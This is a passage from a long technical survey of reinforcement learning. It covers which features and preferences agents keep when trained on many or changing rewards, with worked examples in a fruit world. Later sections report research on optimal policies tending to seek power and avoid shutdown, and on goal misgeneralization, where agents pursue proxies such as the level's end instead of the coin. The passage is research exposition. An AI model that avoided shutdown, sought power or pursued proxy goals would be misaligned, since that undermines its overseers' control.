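Calling FB "reward-agnostic" means that its training uses no reward and that, if the factorization is exact for every z, the agent is optimal for every bounded reward. In a finite world, an exact factorization requires at least as many dimensions as there are state-action pairs, and data that include every pair. With fewer dimensions, the agent performs better on some rewards than on others, as the blurred goals in the maze showed.

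The data have a similar effect. The agent computes z as an average over its data, so if the basket never appears there, a reward for taking it contributes nothing to z. The training error is also an average over the data, so rare events affect it less. A mistake about a pair that makes up 1% of the data counts a tenth as much as the same mistake about a pair that makes up 10%. A designer can also add a bias on purpose. In Ms. Pacman, Touati and Ollivier let B depend only on the agent's position, which allows any reward based on position but none based on other things, such as where the monsters are.

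Random task vectors also have a bias, even when they treat every state-action pair alike. In the exact table for the fruit world, z is the list of nine rewards. If each reward is drawn independently from the same bell curve, the best first move is Down about 44% of the time, Left about 35% and Right about 21%. Room C offers three items, so the best of them is likely to be worth more than the single item in room B. An agent that trains on these task vectors therefore practices going to room C about twice as often as room B. This does no harm if the table is exact, but a network with limited capacity will probably get better at what it practices most. If the agent also explores by following random task vectors, as it did in Ms. Pacman, its data will contain more of room C too.

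These biases affect how well the agent pursues a given reward, which is different from having a goal of its own. In the original method, every action is worth F·z, so if z is zero, all actions are worth zero and the agent has no preference among them. Meta Motivo's policy also maximizes αQ_D, which z does not multiply. Whatever the reward, the policy therefore also favors moving like the people in the recordings, and that preference comes from its trained parameters.

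## Which features remain after training on many rewards

An agent can keep seeking apples after their reward weight falls to zero only if its network still responds to apples, or to something that tends to appear with them. So it helps to know which features remain in the network before asking which preferences persist.

Most of the theory concerns networks with a linear last layer. The earlier layers turn each state into a short list of numbers, the learned features, and the last layer multiplies these by output weights to predict a reward or a value for each training task. Training determines what these features are, so they may not correspond to simple categories such as apples or berries.

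### Training on a few rewards

Suppose an agent trains on several rewards, each a weighted sum of the same d unknown features. If r lists the training rewards for a step and each row of a matrix W holds one task's weights, then r = Wφ. As long as d of the tasks are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others, Barreto and colleagues point out that one can solve for the features:

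φ = (WᵀW)⁻¹Wᵀr.

The features are therefore a linear transformation of the rewards, so the training rewards can express any reward that the features can. This is why the agent in the 3D room could use its four training rewards as features. The successor features are then the old policies' action values under those rewards.

A network only has to represent the span of its training rewards to predict them, so it can leave out any property that none of them depends on. Suppose an agent in the fruit world trains on two rewards, neither of which depends on berries. The first gives 1 per apple, and the second gives the same plus 0.5 for the step Down.

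| Step | Apples | Berries | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go Left | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Go Right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Go Down | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Take the berries in room B | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Take the apples in room C | 1.3 | 0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Take the berries in room C | 0 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Take the basket in room C | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The first reward equals the number of apples, and twice the difference between the two rewards equals the number of steps Down. No combination of the rewards gives the number of berries, so an agent with these two rewards as its features cannot distinguish two berries from an empty corridor, or the basket from 1.2 apples.

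If a designer introduces a reward of 1 per berry, the agent has to approximate it with its existing features. Least squares on one example of each of the nine possible moves gives apples a weight of about 0.33 and the step Down a weight of zero, because the basket is the only item the features can detect that contains berries, and it also contains apples. The agent then goes Left, takes the half apple and gets no berries. It does this because a feature is missing, though to an observer it would look like a lasting preference for apples.

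A real network may leave out less than this argument allows. If the input is an image containing berries, even randomly initialized layers pass on some information about them, and the argument doesn't imply that training removes it. A property can also become useful by predicting a reward, as berries would if they grew only beside apple trees.

A similar result holds for classification. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel, 2024) considers a network that receives noisy observations of a hidden point with D coordinates and must classify which side of several boundaries the point is on. One coordinate could stand for food and another for water, and the slope of each boundary could reflect how much the animal currently prefers one to the other. The paper proves that if there are at least D tasks whose boundaries cover every direction, any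 optimal classifier must encode an estimate of the point. With the usual output functions, a linear readout can approximately recover this estimate. The formula contains (CᵀC)⁻¹Cᵀ, where the rows of C are the tasks' weightings, just as W holds the weights above. The guarantee does not apply if every task ignores water.

Recurrent networks and small transformers trained on such tasks behaved as the theorem predicts. However, individual units in the recurrent networks responded to mixtures of the coordinates, so a coordinate can be easy to read from the whole network even if no single unit represents it alone. The experiments used supervised learning, where the network receives the correct answers, so they are weaker evidence about agents that learn from their own value estimates.

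Bellemare, Dabney and colleagues (2019) note in *A Geometric Perspective on Optimal Representations for Reinforcement Learning* that a network trained on a single reward can use the value function as its only feature, with an output weight of 1. For the apple-lover, that feature would be 1.45 at the junction and 0.5, 0 and 1.3 in rooms A, B and C. It gives exact predictions but is of little use for any other reward. A designer who knows the reward in advance can choose a richer set of features called the Krylov basis, which *Spectral Representation-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists among earlier methods. The Krylov features are the reward and the rewards expected one step later, two steps later and so on, so they too are specific to that reward.

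### Training on very many rewards

A network trained on thousands of random rewards but limited to d features cannot represent every reward exactly. The features it should keep depend on the values it has to predict.

For a fixed policy, the values of all the states are V = Mr, where r lists the reward for being in each state and M = (I − γP)⁻¹ is the successor representation. Bellemare and colleagues consider a network that fits many such lists of values by regression. For any given features, the best fit to V is its projection onto their span. The average squared error is therefore smallest when the features span the d leading eigenvectors of E[VVᵀ], the principal components of the values. If the rewards for different states are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, then

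E[VVᵀ] = M E[rrᵀ] Mᵀ = MMᵀ.

The eigenvectors of MMᵀ, called the left singular vectors of M, are the patterns over the states that account for most of the variation in values. A set of rewards, one for each state, gives the same features.

In the fruit world, suppose the agent chooses its exit at random. With γ = 0.9, the row of M for the junction is 1 for the junction itself and 0.3 for each room. The patterns, in order of how much variation they account for, are:

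| Values at the junction and in rooms A, B and C | Eigenvalue of MMᵀ |
|---|---|
| (1, 0.45, 0.45, 0.45) | 1.67 |
| Differences between rooms, such as (0, 1, −1, 0) | 1, for two independent patterns |
| (1, −0.75, −0.75, −0.75) | 0.60 |

With one feature, the network would keep the first pattern, which does not distinguish the rooms, even though almost every random reward treats them differently. With two features, the theorem does not determine the result, because the differences between rooms are tied and the network could keep any one of them. With three, it would lose only the last pattern, in which the junction is worth a lot and all the rooms are worth little. That seldom happens, because part of the junction's value comes from the rooms.

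Even with three features, the theorem determines only the subspace they span. The network could represent the difference between room A and room B with one feature or spread it across all three, since the output weights can compensate. Two networks trained on the same rewards might therefore make the same predictions without sharing any individual feature.

The size of the first pattern left out also limits how well an agent can do. *Spectral Alignment in Forward-Backward Representations via Temporal Abstraction* (2026) bounds the losses of forward-backward agents that repeat each action several times. For an agent with d features, the bound depends on this size, given by the (d + 1)th eigenvalue of the transition matrix.

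The features that remain depend on the training rewards as well as the dynamics. If the rewards have covariance Σ instead of the identity, E[VVᵀ] becomes MΣMᵀ. For instance, when every reward is a weighted sum of apples and berries, the two successor features ψ are enough to predict the values of one fixed policy under all of the rewards. If berries always have zero weight, one feature is enough. So training on more rewards of the same kind need not add features.

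A network needs more features if each reward has its own best policy. The optimal values at the junction and in rooms A, B and C are (1.45, 0.5, 0, 1.3) for the apple-lover, (1.8, 1, 2, 1.3) for the berry-lover and (2.16, 1, 2, 2.4) at weights (1, 1). None of these lists is a weighted sum of the other two, because only the third policy takes the basket. A network that predicts all three exactly therefore needs three features, although the rewards depend on only two properties.

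Bellemare and colleagues originally had the stricter aim of finding the features with the smallest worst-case error over every possible policy. Only certain deterministic policies matter for the worst case, but finding even one of them can be computationally intractable. Averaging over a chosen set of value functions is easier, but the result then depends on which set is chosen. They warn that using the values of randomly chosen policies may put too much weight on behavior nobody cares about.

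### How temporal-difference learning changes the result

The regression above assumes that the network learns from complete returns. Most agents instead use temporal-difference (TD) learning, which updates step by step using the Bellman equation. This can lead to different features, even with the same rewards.

Lyle and Rowland (2021), in *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics*, start with an agent that stores a separate value for each state. On average, its estimates V move toward the true values V* according to

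V(t) − V* = exp(−t(I − γP)) (V(0) − V*).

An initial error along an eigenvector of P with eigenvalue λ shrinks at a rate of 1 − γλ. With γ = 0.9, an error that is the same in every state (λ = 1) shrinks at a rate of 0.1, while one that changes sign at every step (λ = −1) shrinks at 1.9. After a while, most of the remaining error varies slowly along the agent's path, so the agent's estimates contain information about the dynamics even if there is no reward. If the agent learns from complete returns, all errors shrink at the same rate and this effect disappears.

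Lyle and Rowland then consider a network that makes many predictions from shared features Φ, a matrix with one row per state. They let the number of predictions go to infinity while the number of features stays fixed. They give each prediction random output weights and never train them, which makes the equations solvable.

In one version, called an ensemble, every output predicts the value of the same reward. If there is no reward, the features follow

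dΦ/dt = −(I − γP)Φ.

Without a reward, the features shrink toward zero, but the slowly varying patterns shrink last, so the features' subspace approaches the one spanned by the leading eigenvectors of the transition matrix P. With a reward, the limit depends on how the output weights and the learning rate are scaled. In one of the two cases analyzed, training on infinitely many predictions of the same reward makes every feature a multiple of the same value function.

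In the other version, each output predicts the value of its own random reward. The features then approach MZ, where each column of Z is a random combination of the training rewards, so each feature is the value function of a random reward. The features don't collapse, and their covariance is MΣMᵀ, the same matrix as in the regression. They vary most along its leading eigenvectors, which are the left singular vectors of M when the rewards are independent.

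This suggested that predicting random rewards should help agents that rarely receive a real one. Lyle and Rowland tested the idea on a few Atari games and found that it generally helped, most notably in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where rewards are very rare. To their surprise, it also helped in games with frequent rewards, although learning was unstable in one of them.

The assumption that the output weights are untrained is important. Lyle and Rowland also ran the ensemble equations in a four-room grid with output weights that could change, using 10 features and 20 predictions. One feature soon came to resemble a slowly varying eigenvector, as the theory predicts, but it later turned into the most rapidly varying eigenvector.

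In *Bootstrapped Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Le Lan, Tu and colleagues (2023) assume that the output weights are always the best ones for the current features. A set of features spans an invariant subspace of the transition matrix P if the expected value of each feature one step later is a weighted sum of the current features. If there is one training reward for each state, all states are weighted equally, and P has real eigenvalues and a full set of eigenvectors, TD learning could stop at any invariant subspace. But all of these subspaces are unstable except the one spanned by the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, so a small disturbance will push the features away from the others. This does not prove that training converges, because the features could also diverge.

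Sometimes there is no leading subspace to converge to. In Le Lan and colleagues' example, an agent moves around a cycle of three states, always in the same direction. The leading pattern is constant across the states. The other two vary like a sine and a cosine around the circle, and each step turns either of them into a mixture of both. A network with two features can represent the constant and only one of this pair, but the subspace they span is not invariant. In simulations, the learned subspace kept rotating without converging.

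The rotation changes the features, but it does no harm, at least in this example. Averaged over random rewards, every subspace the network passes through is equally good for learning a new value function by TD.

For general training rewards, the places where TD learning could stop are invariant subspaces of

M GGᵀ Ξ,

where the columns of G are the training rewards and the diagonal matrix Ξ holds the share of the data that comes from each state. This expression contains everything that shapes the features in this theory: the dynamics and policy through M, the rewards through G and the data through Ξ. With a single reward g, it reduces to the value function Mg multiplied by a row vector, so the leading feature is the value function again.

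TD learning gives the same subspace as regression on complete returns if P is symmetric, the states are equally weighted and the training rewards are orthogonal and equally large, with at least one for every state. In most environments the two subspaces differ. *Towards a Better Understanding of Representation Dynamics under TD-learning* (Tang and Munos, 2023) shows that training the features and output weights together never increases a weighted measure of value error if the environment is reversible, meaning the agent moves between any two states equally often in each direction. In 100 random environments that probably violated this condition, the error still tended to fall, though not always steadily.

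All these results treat the features of each state as freely adjustable numbers, but in a real network, changing the features of one state affects those of others. *On the Feature Evolution of Temporal Difference Learning* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes two-layer networks that take one gradient step for each new set of targets. The environments have a fixed number of stages, each with its own network, and hidden quadratic features determine what happens next.

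Proofs show that an earlier stage with no reward of its own can acquire useful features from the later stage's value estimates, even while those estimates are still inaccurate. Information about the reward spreads backward by one stage per update. So a network can learn to represent something that never carried a reward, as long as that thing predicts something that did. The proofs cover only a specially constructed family of environments.

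### Proto-value networks

*Proto-Value Networks* (Farebrother, Greaves and colleagues, 2023) applied many-reward training on a larger scale, to 46 Atari games. The name comes from proto-value functions, older features that reflect the layout of an environment. They correspond to the leading patterns in the successor representation of an agent that acts at random.

The researchers trained a large network on recorded gameplay without using the game's score. Each training reward came from a small random network, which they adjusted to output 1 for a chosen fraction of screens and 0 for the rest. The large network learned to predict the value of acting at random under each of 100 such rewards. The researchers then froze its features and trained only a linear layer on top, using the game's real score.

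After training on the real score for 3.75 million steps, the agent was competitive in many games with a standard agent that had trained its whole network for 50 million steps. It also did better overall than agents whose features came from several other methods, including imitation of the recorded play. In a plot of the learned features for one game, screens that were close in time lay close together, consistent with the slowly varying patterns in the theory.

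Training on more rewards did not always produce better features. In a separate test on five games, the smallest networks learned their best features from 10 or fewer rewards, and the largest from 50 to 100. The theory does not explain this, since more random rewards should only improve the estimate of the leading subspace. Farebrother and colleagues were also puzzled that networks with tens of millions of parameters could handle so few tasks.

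The features were much worse when the researchers assigned rewards with a hash function, which can give nearly identical screens different rewards. Predicting the value of the best policy for each reward, instead of the value of acting at random, also lowered performance. The researchers suspect this is because learning about the best policies from recorded play is less stable.

### Choosing the training rewards

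*A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that training on random rewards relies on the hope that a diverse enough set will cover later rewards. Le Lan and colleagues estimated how many rewards this takes when a network learns from complete returns. Their bound guarantees that the learned subspace is within a distance ε of the best one only if there are at least 1/ε² more rewards than features, which means at least 100 more for a distance of 0.1. It also requires a clear gap between the last pattern the network keeps and the first one it drops. The fruit world with two features has no such gap, so even a huge number of rewards would not determine which difference between the rooms the network keeps.

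They also compared several kinds of random reward in a four-room grid. With enough tasks, mutually orthogonal rewards gave the most accurate subspace under both learning methods. The ranking of the other rewards depended on the method. Rewards of 1 in some states and 0 in others did worst with complete returns. With TD learning, they did well for many numbers of tasks, and ordinary Gaussian rewards did worst. In a further test, training on rewards that reflected the environment's dynamics gave a better start on a new task than training on Gaussian rewards.

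Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026), in *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling*, study what happens after the features are in place, when an agent learns policies for many reward weights z. Most methods draw z uniformly from all directions. If ψ is a policy's discounted feature total from the start of a run, its return is ψ·z. For a random z of length 1 in d dimensions, the variance of the return across policies is on average

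(sum of the variances of the entries of ψ) / d.

If the features stay bounded as their dimension d grows, the difference in return between good and bad policies shrinks toward zero, and noise in training can hide it. This happens because an agent can produce only a limited range of feature totals, and most random directions for the reward weights have little to do with that range.

Bendib and colleagues instead take segments of recorded behavior, compute each segment's feature total, and rescale it to length 1 to get a task vector z. They fit a distribution to these vectors and draw the training tasks from it. With simulated walking and running robots, this method improved performance on unseen rewards by an average of 20% and beat uniform sampling in 13 of 15 comparisons. With 750 or 1,000 features, agents trained on uniform tasks almost completely failed in two of the three environments,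 while those trained with the new method still performed fairly well. Adding uniformly sampled tasks to the new ones generally made the results worse.

The features were the same in both conditions, so these results show that the choice of rewards affects what an agent can do with its features, but not that it changes the features themselves. The method also underrepresents behavior that is possible but rare in the data. In the fruit world, with apples and berries as the features, a run through room A for the half apple gives z = (1, 0), and the basket gives (0.71, 0.71). No run gives a negative weight, so the agent would get little or no practice at avoiding berries.

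### What changes when the policy changes

Nearly all of the theory above assumes a fixed policy, but an agent that trains on one reward after another keeps changing its policy, and M changes with it. If an agent in the fruit world always goes Left, the leading pattern for random rewards is (1, 0.65, 0, 0), which groups the junction with room A. If it switches to always going Right, the pattern becomes (1, 0, 0.65, 0), about 45 degrees from the first, even though the rooms and the distribution of training rewards are the same. An agent that learns only from its own experience would also stop getting data from room A, so Ξ would change as well.

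Lyle and Rowland measured a milder form of this effect in a chain of states. They improved a policy step by step and computed four features from each version. The further apart two versions were in the sequence, the worse the features from one generally fitted the values of the other.

Training on several policies at once does not necessarily solve the problem. In the limit of many tasks, an ensemble that predicts the values of several policies behaves as if it were predicting the values of a single, average policy. For the two fruit policies, this average policy goes Left half the time and Right half the time. The network can keep separate features for each policy if the output weights for different policies start in orthogonal subspaces.

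Old features might also persist because the network has become less able to replace them. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (Lyle, 2022) describes capacity loss, in which networks gradually become less able to fit new targets during reinforcement learning. If a network still represents apples after training on a long series of rewards, the rewards may all have involved apples, or the network may have become too rigid to replace the feature.

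According to the theory, if the dynamics, policy, data and reward distribution all stay the same, training tends to favor a particular subspace of features, though it may not settle there. The individual features within that subspace are arbitrary, and the subspace can change when the policy changes.

Immediate rewards, unlike values, do not depend on what the agent does next. The number of apples in a basket is the same wherever the agent goes afterward. A network trained to predict rewards could therefore keep the same apple feature through every change of policy, while one that predicts only values would have to keep revising its features. Apples that matter in every task are a good candidate for a lasting feature, but an agent could represent them accurately and still be indifferent to them.

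## Which preferences persist when the reward changes during training

An agent keeps seeking apples after the reward changes if it learned to do so in earlier training and has not learned to stop in later training. What it can learn depends first on how much it knows about the current reward.

### When the agent cannot tell which reward applies

The simplest case is a policy with no information about the reward weights. A designer draws new weights for every episode, and the policy neither receives them nor observes its rewards as it acts. It therefore behaves the same way whatever the weights are, so its successor features ψ, counted from the start of the episode, are the same for every draw. Its average return is

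E[ψ·w] = ψ·E[w] = ψ·w̄,

where w̄ is the average of the reward weights. The best policy for the whole mixture of rewards is thus the best policy for a single reward, the average one. The learning signal follows the same rule. For any given policy, the gradient of the return is linear in w, so the updates from different episodes average out to the update for w̄, with some extra noise.

Suppose the fruit weights are (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability, so their mean w̄ is (0.5, 0.5). At those mean weights, as before, going Down for the basket is worth 1.08, going Left 0.95, and going Right 0.9. The policy therefore takes the basket, which neither the apple-lover nor the berry-lover would do.

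A feature whose weight averages zero has no effect on the policy. If an apple is always worth 1 and a berry is equally likely to be worth 1 or −1, then w̄ is (1, 0). The policy goes Left and takes the half apple, as the apple-lover does, even though berries had a nonzero weight in every episode. If an apple is instead worth 1 in nine episodes out of ten and nothing in the tenth, its average weight is 0.9, and the policy seeks apples in the tenth episode too. The preference persists in a sense, but only because the policy cannot distinguish the tenth episode from the others.

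The result fails once the agent can infer the weights. Under the same even mixture of (1, 0) and (0, 1), an agent that observes its reward after each step can learn the weights by going Left. If the apple gives a reward of 1, the agent takes the half apple next, for a total of 1.45. If the apple gives no reward, it takes the berry instead, for a total of 0.9. The average is 1.175, which is higher than the 1.08 for the basket, so the agent now goes Left. The step Down doesn't reveal the weights because it gives no reward under either set.

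A feature whose weight averages zero can also influence the agent's choices again if the agent can learn the weight and use it later. Suppose berries are worth 1 or −1 as before, but the weights last for three runs and the agent remembers what happened. Taking the basket in the first run earns 0.37 less on average than going Left, but the agent learns whether berries are good. In each later run, it can then take the basket for 2.16 if they are good and go Left for 1.45 if they are not, which raises its average reward by 0.355. One later run would not quite make up for the initial loss, but two do. The agent therefore starts by eating berries, even though they are worth zero on average.

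### Keeping options open

Suppose instead that someone tells the agent the weights just after its first move. The value of a move is then the average of its optimal values, one for each possible reward:

| First move | Weights never known | Weights known after the move | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.95 | 1.175 | 0.225 |
| Right | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Down | 1.08 | 1.17 | 0.09 |

The last column is the value of learning the weights before choosing an item. It can't be negative, because the average of the best returns, E[max ψ·w], is at least as high as the best average return, max ψ·E[w]. It is zero for Right because room B has only one item.

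Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, used average optimal values to define an agent's power, in the sense of its ability to achieve many different goals. They subtract the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect, and rescale the rest:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)].

If each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, a state the agent can never leave has a POWER of 1/2. A state where the agent can either stay for good or move to one other state and stay there has a POWER of 2/3, the expected maximum of two draws.

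Turner and colleagues argue mainly from symmetry. In the fruit world, each of the nine moves can have its own reward. If going Right is better than going Down under some assignment of rewards, the preference can be reversed by swapping the rewards for those two steps, and swapping the reward for the berries in room B with the reward for any one item in room C. Down is then better because room C now offers whatever room B offered before, plus two further items. So every assignment of rewards that favors Right has a partner that favors Down, but some that favor Down have no partner that favors Right. They prove general versions of this for worlds where the options after one action contain a copy of the options after another.

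"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" also shows that, for agents that maximize their average reward over unlimited time, most reward functions favor avoiding any particular state the agent can't leave. In *Pac-Man*, for example, dying leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of other outcomes possible. Shutdown is also a state the agent can't leave, which is why people cite the result in debates about AI safety.

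Turner and colleagues give several reasons for caution. Their theorems concern optimal policies in finite, fully observable worlds, and learned policies are rarely optimal. "Most rewards" counts every rearrangement of a reward equally, whereas designers try to choose good rewards. An action that leads to more power can also be the wrong choice for most rewards. In one small world, an action leads to a POWER of 3/4 and its alternative to 2/3, yet the first action is optimal for only a third of random rewards.

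With the fruit weights, Left has a slightly higher average optimal value than Down in the table above, even though room C offers more items than room A. The symmetry argument does not apply here because it requires rewards that can move freely from one item to another, which is impossible when rewards are built from a few shared features.

Nor do the theorems say that training on many rewards gives an agent a taste for options. They describe what is optimal under each reward when the agent knows it. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), deals with the case in between, where the agent acts for a while before a person reveals the reward. If the chance of this is p at every step, the best policy until then is the one that maximizes

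(1 − p) × (average reward) + p × (average optimal value)

in each state, with a discount factor of (1 − p)γ. When p is close to zero, only the average reward matters, as in the derivation above. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022), which presents this analysis as a separate paper, concludes that such an agent should stay able to carry out a wide range of plausible tasks.

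The thesis tested the idea in two small grids, revealing a random reward after 10 of 20 steps. An ordinary agent went straight to its first goal, while a more cautious agent was penalized for changing its ability to pursue other rewards. The cautious agent scored higher on 780 of 1,000 random rewards in a grid where the direct route pushed a crate irreversibly into a corner. It scored higher on 493, no better than chance, in a grid where the direct route only involved bumping into a passing person. The thesis does not explain the difference, but bumping into someone may close off fewer options. An agent trained on many rewards has a reason to protect its options if it could otherwise lose them and will learn the current reward in time to use them.

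### Proxies that the reward does not rule out

These results describe the best policy, but often several policies earn the same reward in training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of a problem that can follow. In goal misgeneralization, a term Rohin Shah proposed, an agent stays competent in a new environment but pursues something other than the reward it trained on.

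The best-known example in "Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent runs past obstacles to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so any split of the reward between the features "coin" and "right-hand end" would have fitted equally well. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. The training levels had varied in layout, but this did not help because it never separated the two features. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behavior, and more random levels improved it further.

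An imperfect proxy can also persist. In a maze game where the cheese was always in the top right corner, the agent learned to go to the corner. The researchers then trained agents with the cheese anywhere in a region around that corner. The agents kept using the corner as a proxy until the region was quite large, even though going there no longer guaranteed cheese.

In another game, the agent needed keys to open chests, and only opening a chest earned a reward. Chests were twice as common as keys in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When keys were instead twice as common as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, which only delayed its reward.

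Different parts of one agent's network can learn different proxies. The CoinRun agent had a policy and a separate output that estimated values. The estimated value was highest beside the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran through it and away from the spot with the highest estimated value in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall.

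These experiments show that agents learn proxies, but not how to predict which ones. In one test, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then had it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so color mattered more than shape. Later experiments generally found the opposite.

### Preferences left by earlier training

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, directly tested what an agent retains after training on one reward and then another. Their agents saw images of random 8 × 8 mazes. Reaching the goal object, such as a red cross, gave a reward of 1 and ended the episode, and every other step gave a reward of −0.1.

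The goals were 12 objects, which came in three colors (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring). The researchers trained one agent on each object for 3 million steps. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy for another 3 million steps on a different red or black object. They left out blue in the second stage because red and blue play equivalent roles in the images. That gave 12 agents with one stage of training and 96 with two. Another 190 agents had a second, worthless object in their mazes during at least part of their training, which brought the total to 298.

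For the tests, the researchers added a new color and two new shapes, which made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent was tested on each pair in 100 mazes, and the researchers recorded which object, if either, it reached first.

Nothing in training required the agents to have consistent preferences between these objects, but they largely did. The researchers used three quarters of each agent's pairs to give every object a score for that agent, like a chess rating. Excluding near-ties, the scores predicted which object the agent would choose more often in the remaining pairs with 89.7% accuracy. This figure measures how well an agent's choices predict its other choices, not how well its choices can be predicted from its training.

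To see what the agents valued, Brown and Young averaged the scores of all objects that shared a feature. Using the 108 agents that had trained without a second object, they found the following:

- Early preferences persisted. An agent that trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, although neither feature had led to a reward in the second stage.
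- Repeated features became stronger. When both goals were red, the agent valued red more than if only the second had been.
- Existing preferences blocked new ones. An agent that trained on a red diamond and then a red cross cared much less about crosses than an agent that had trained only on the red cross.

The order of the stages also mattered when the goals shared a feature, but had no strong effect when they did not.

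Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than color, contrary to the yellow gem result, but this depended on the object. The agent trained on a red cross mainly sought crosses, while the agent trained on a red diamond mainly sought red objects. Black, which was also the color of the maze walls, had very little influence.

### Training as repeated projection

To predict these preferences from an agent's training, Brown and Young describe each agent by ten numbers, in place of the 4.8 million parameters in its network. These can be written u to distinguish them from the reward weights w, since they represent what the agent seeks, not what earns a reward. An object with features φ has the value

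v = φ·Su,

where the matrix S says how salient each feature is and how much training on one feature affects another. Alone in a maze with the object, the agent reaches it with probability p = eᵛ/(1 + eᵛ). With two objects, it chooses between them and reaching neither in proportion to eᵛ, with a value of zero for neither.

The model simulates training by adjusting u to raise p, with a bonus of strength τ for keeping the outcome uncertain. The gradient is

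(1 − τv) p(1 − p) Sᵀφ.

Every update therefore moves u along the same line, Sᵀφ, until v reaches the target 1/τ, where the gradient becomes zero. At that point

u_new = u + (1/τ − φ·Su) / ‖Sᵀφ‖² × Sᵀφ.

Training on a new goal moves u from its old setting to the nearest one that gives that goal its target value. This move is a projection, and training in several stages is a series of projections, each starting where the last one ended.

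If all features are equally salient, S has no cross-effects and the target is 1, an agent that starts from zero and trains on a red cross assigns 0.5 to the colour red and 0.5 to the cross shape. If it then trains on a black cross, that object is already worth 0.5 because of its shape, so training adds 0.25 to black and 0.25 to the cross shape.

| Training | Cross | Red | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
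| Red cross only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Red cross, then black cross | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Black cross only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Black cross, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The main findings are all in the second row, where the preference for red persists, the preference for crosses grows, and the preference for black is half what it would have been without the first stage. Reversing the order of the stages swaps the results for red and black. If the goals shared no features, neither stage would affect preferences for the other's features, and the order would make no difference. Psychologists know the blocking effect from animal conditioning, and Brown and Young note the resemblance to a standard 1972 model of it.

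Real features are not equally salient. With the saliences Brown and Young fitted to their data, and starting from zero, the formula assigns about two thirds of a red cross's value to its shape, but about 56% of a red diamond's value to its color. This matches the difference between those two agents.

The model fits the data reasonably well. The table gives its average error, which is the divergence between its predicted choices and the agents' actual choices (lower is better). For the last column, the researchers fitted each version to agents with one stage of training, then used it to predict the choices of agents with two.

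| Version | All agents | One stage to two stages |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| Ignores the order of stages | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| Uses only the last stage | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Equal probabilities | 0.368 | 0.378 |

The full model also predicted the preferred object in 87.7% of clear choices, or 79.0% when the researchers counted only episodes in which the agent reached one of the objects. Predictions based only on the last training stage were clearly worse, which supports the claim that early training has a lasting effect.

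The evidence that order matters is weaker. On all agents, the version that ignores order does almost as well as the full model. The gap is larger in the last column, where the model predicts the results of a kind of training it was not fitted to. In the equal-salience example, training on both crosses at once would give 0.67 for cross and 0.33 for each color, which is not far from the results of training in sequence. So order may matter little for most pairs of goals, or the model may not capture its effects properly. Brown and Young allow for both possibilities.

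The experiments covered only one network architecture, one learning algorithm, and one kind of maze. The researchers trained each agent from a single random seed, so chance could explain an individual agent's preferences, though it is less likely to explain averages over many agents. No agent trained for more than two stages. The model also assumes that an object's value is a sum over its features, which suits objects defined by color and shape but may not suit other goals.

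If the projection rule held for longer training, a feature shared by all the rewards would come to account for nearly all of an agent's preferences. Suppose an agent trains on crosses in one color after another, with equal salience and a target of 1. Over the first three colors, the value of the cross shape would rise from 0.5 to 0.75 to 0.875, while the third color would get only 0.125. If training instead kept cycling through n colors, the cross would settle at a value of n/(n + 1) and each color at 1/(n + 1), whichever color came first. With 12 colors, the cross would have a value of 0.92 and each color 0.08. This extrapolates from two stages to many, and no experiment has confirmed it.

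Whether an old preference persists also depends on whether it reduces reward in the second stage. An agent that trains on black rings in mazes with no other object loses no reward by still preferring red crosses. If a red cross is present but worthless, going to it wastes steps, and the more often the agent chooses it, the more the model lowers the value of the cross's features. A version of the model fitted only to agents trained without such distractions predicted the other agents' choices about as well as those of the agents it was fitted to, which gives some support to this part of the model.

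The agents had no input for the current reward, and nothing in the test mazes indicated which object, if any, was worth reaching. The results therefore show what agents pursue by default after training, but not that an agent told that red is now worthless would still seek red objects.

### Means treated as ends

In the game with keys and chests, the agent was rewarded for opening chests, but it also came to pursue keys, the means of opening them. Sometimes the reward function itself rewards the means. A designer may add points for progress to speed up learning, or may learn the reward function from people who approve of progress. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows that rewarding the means even slightly can be disastrous.

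They consider a reward r̂ that mixes the true reward r with the optimal value V*, the future reward that a state makes possible. Apart from a change of scale and an added constant, which don't affect the choice of policy,

r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV*,

where β is the degree of mixing. In the terms of successor features, value is ψ·w, so the mixed reward pays for a prediction of good things as if it were one of those things.

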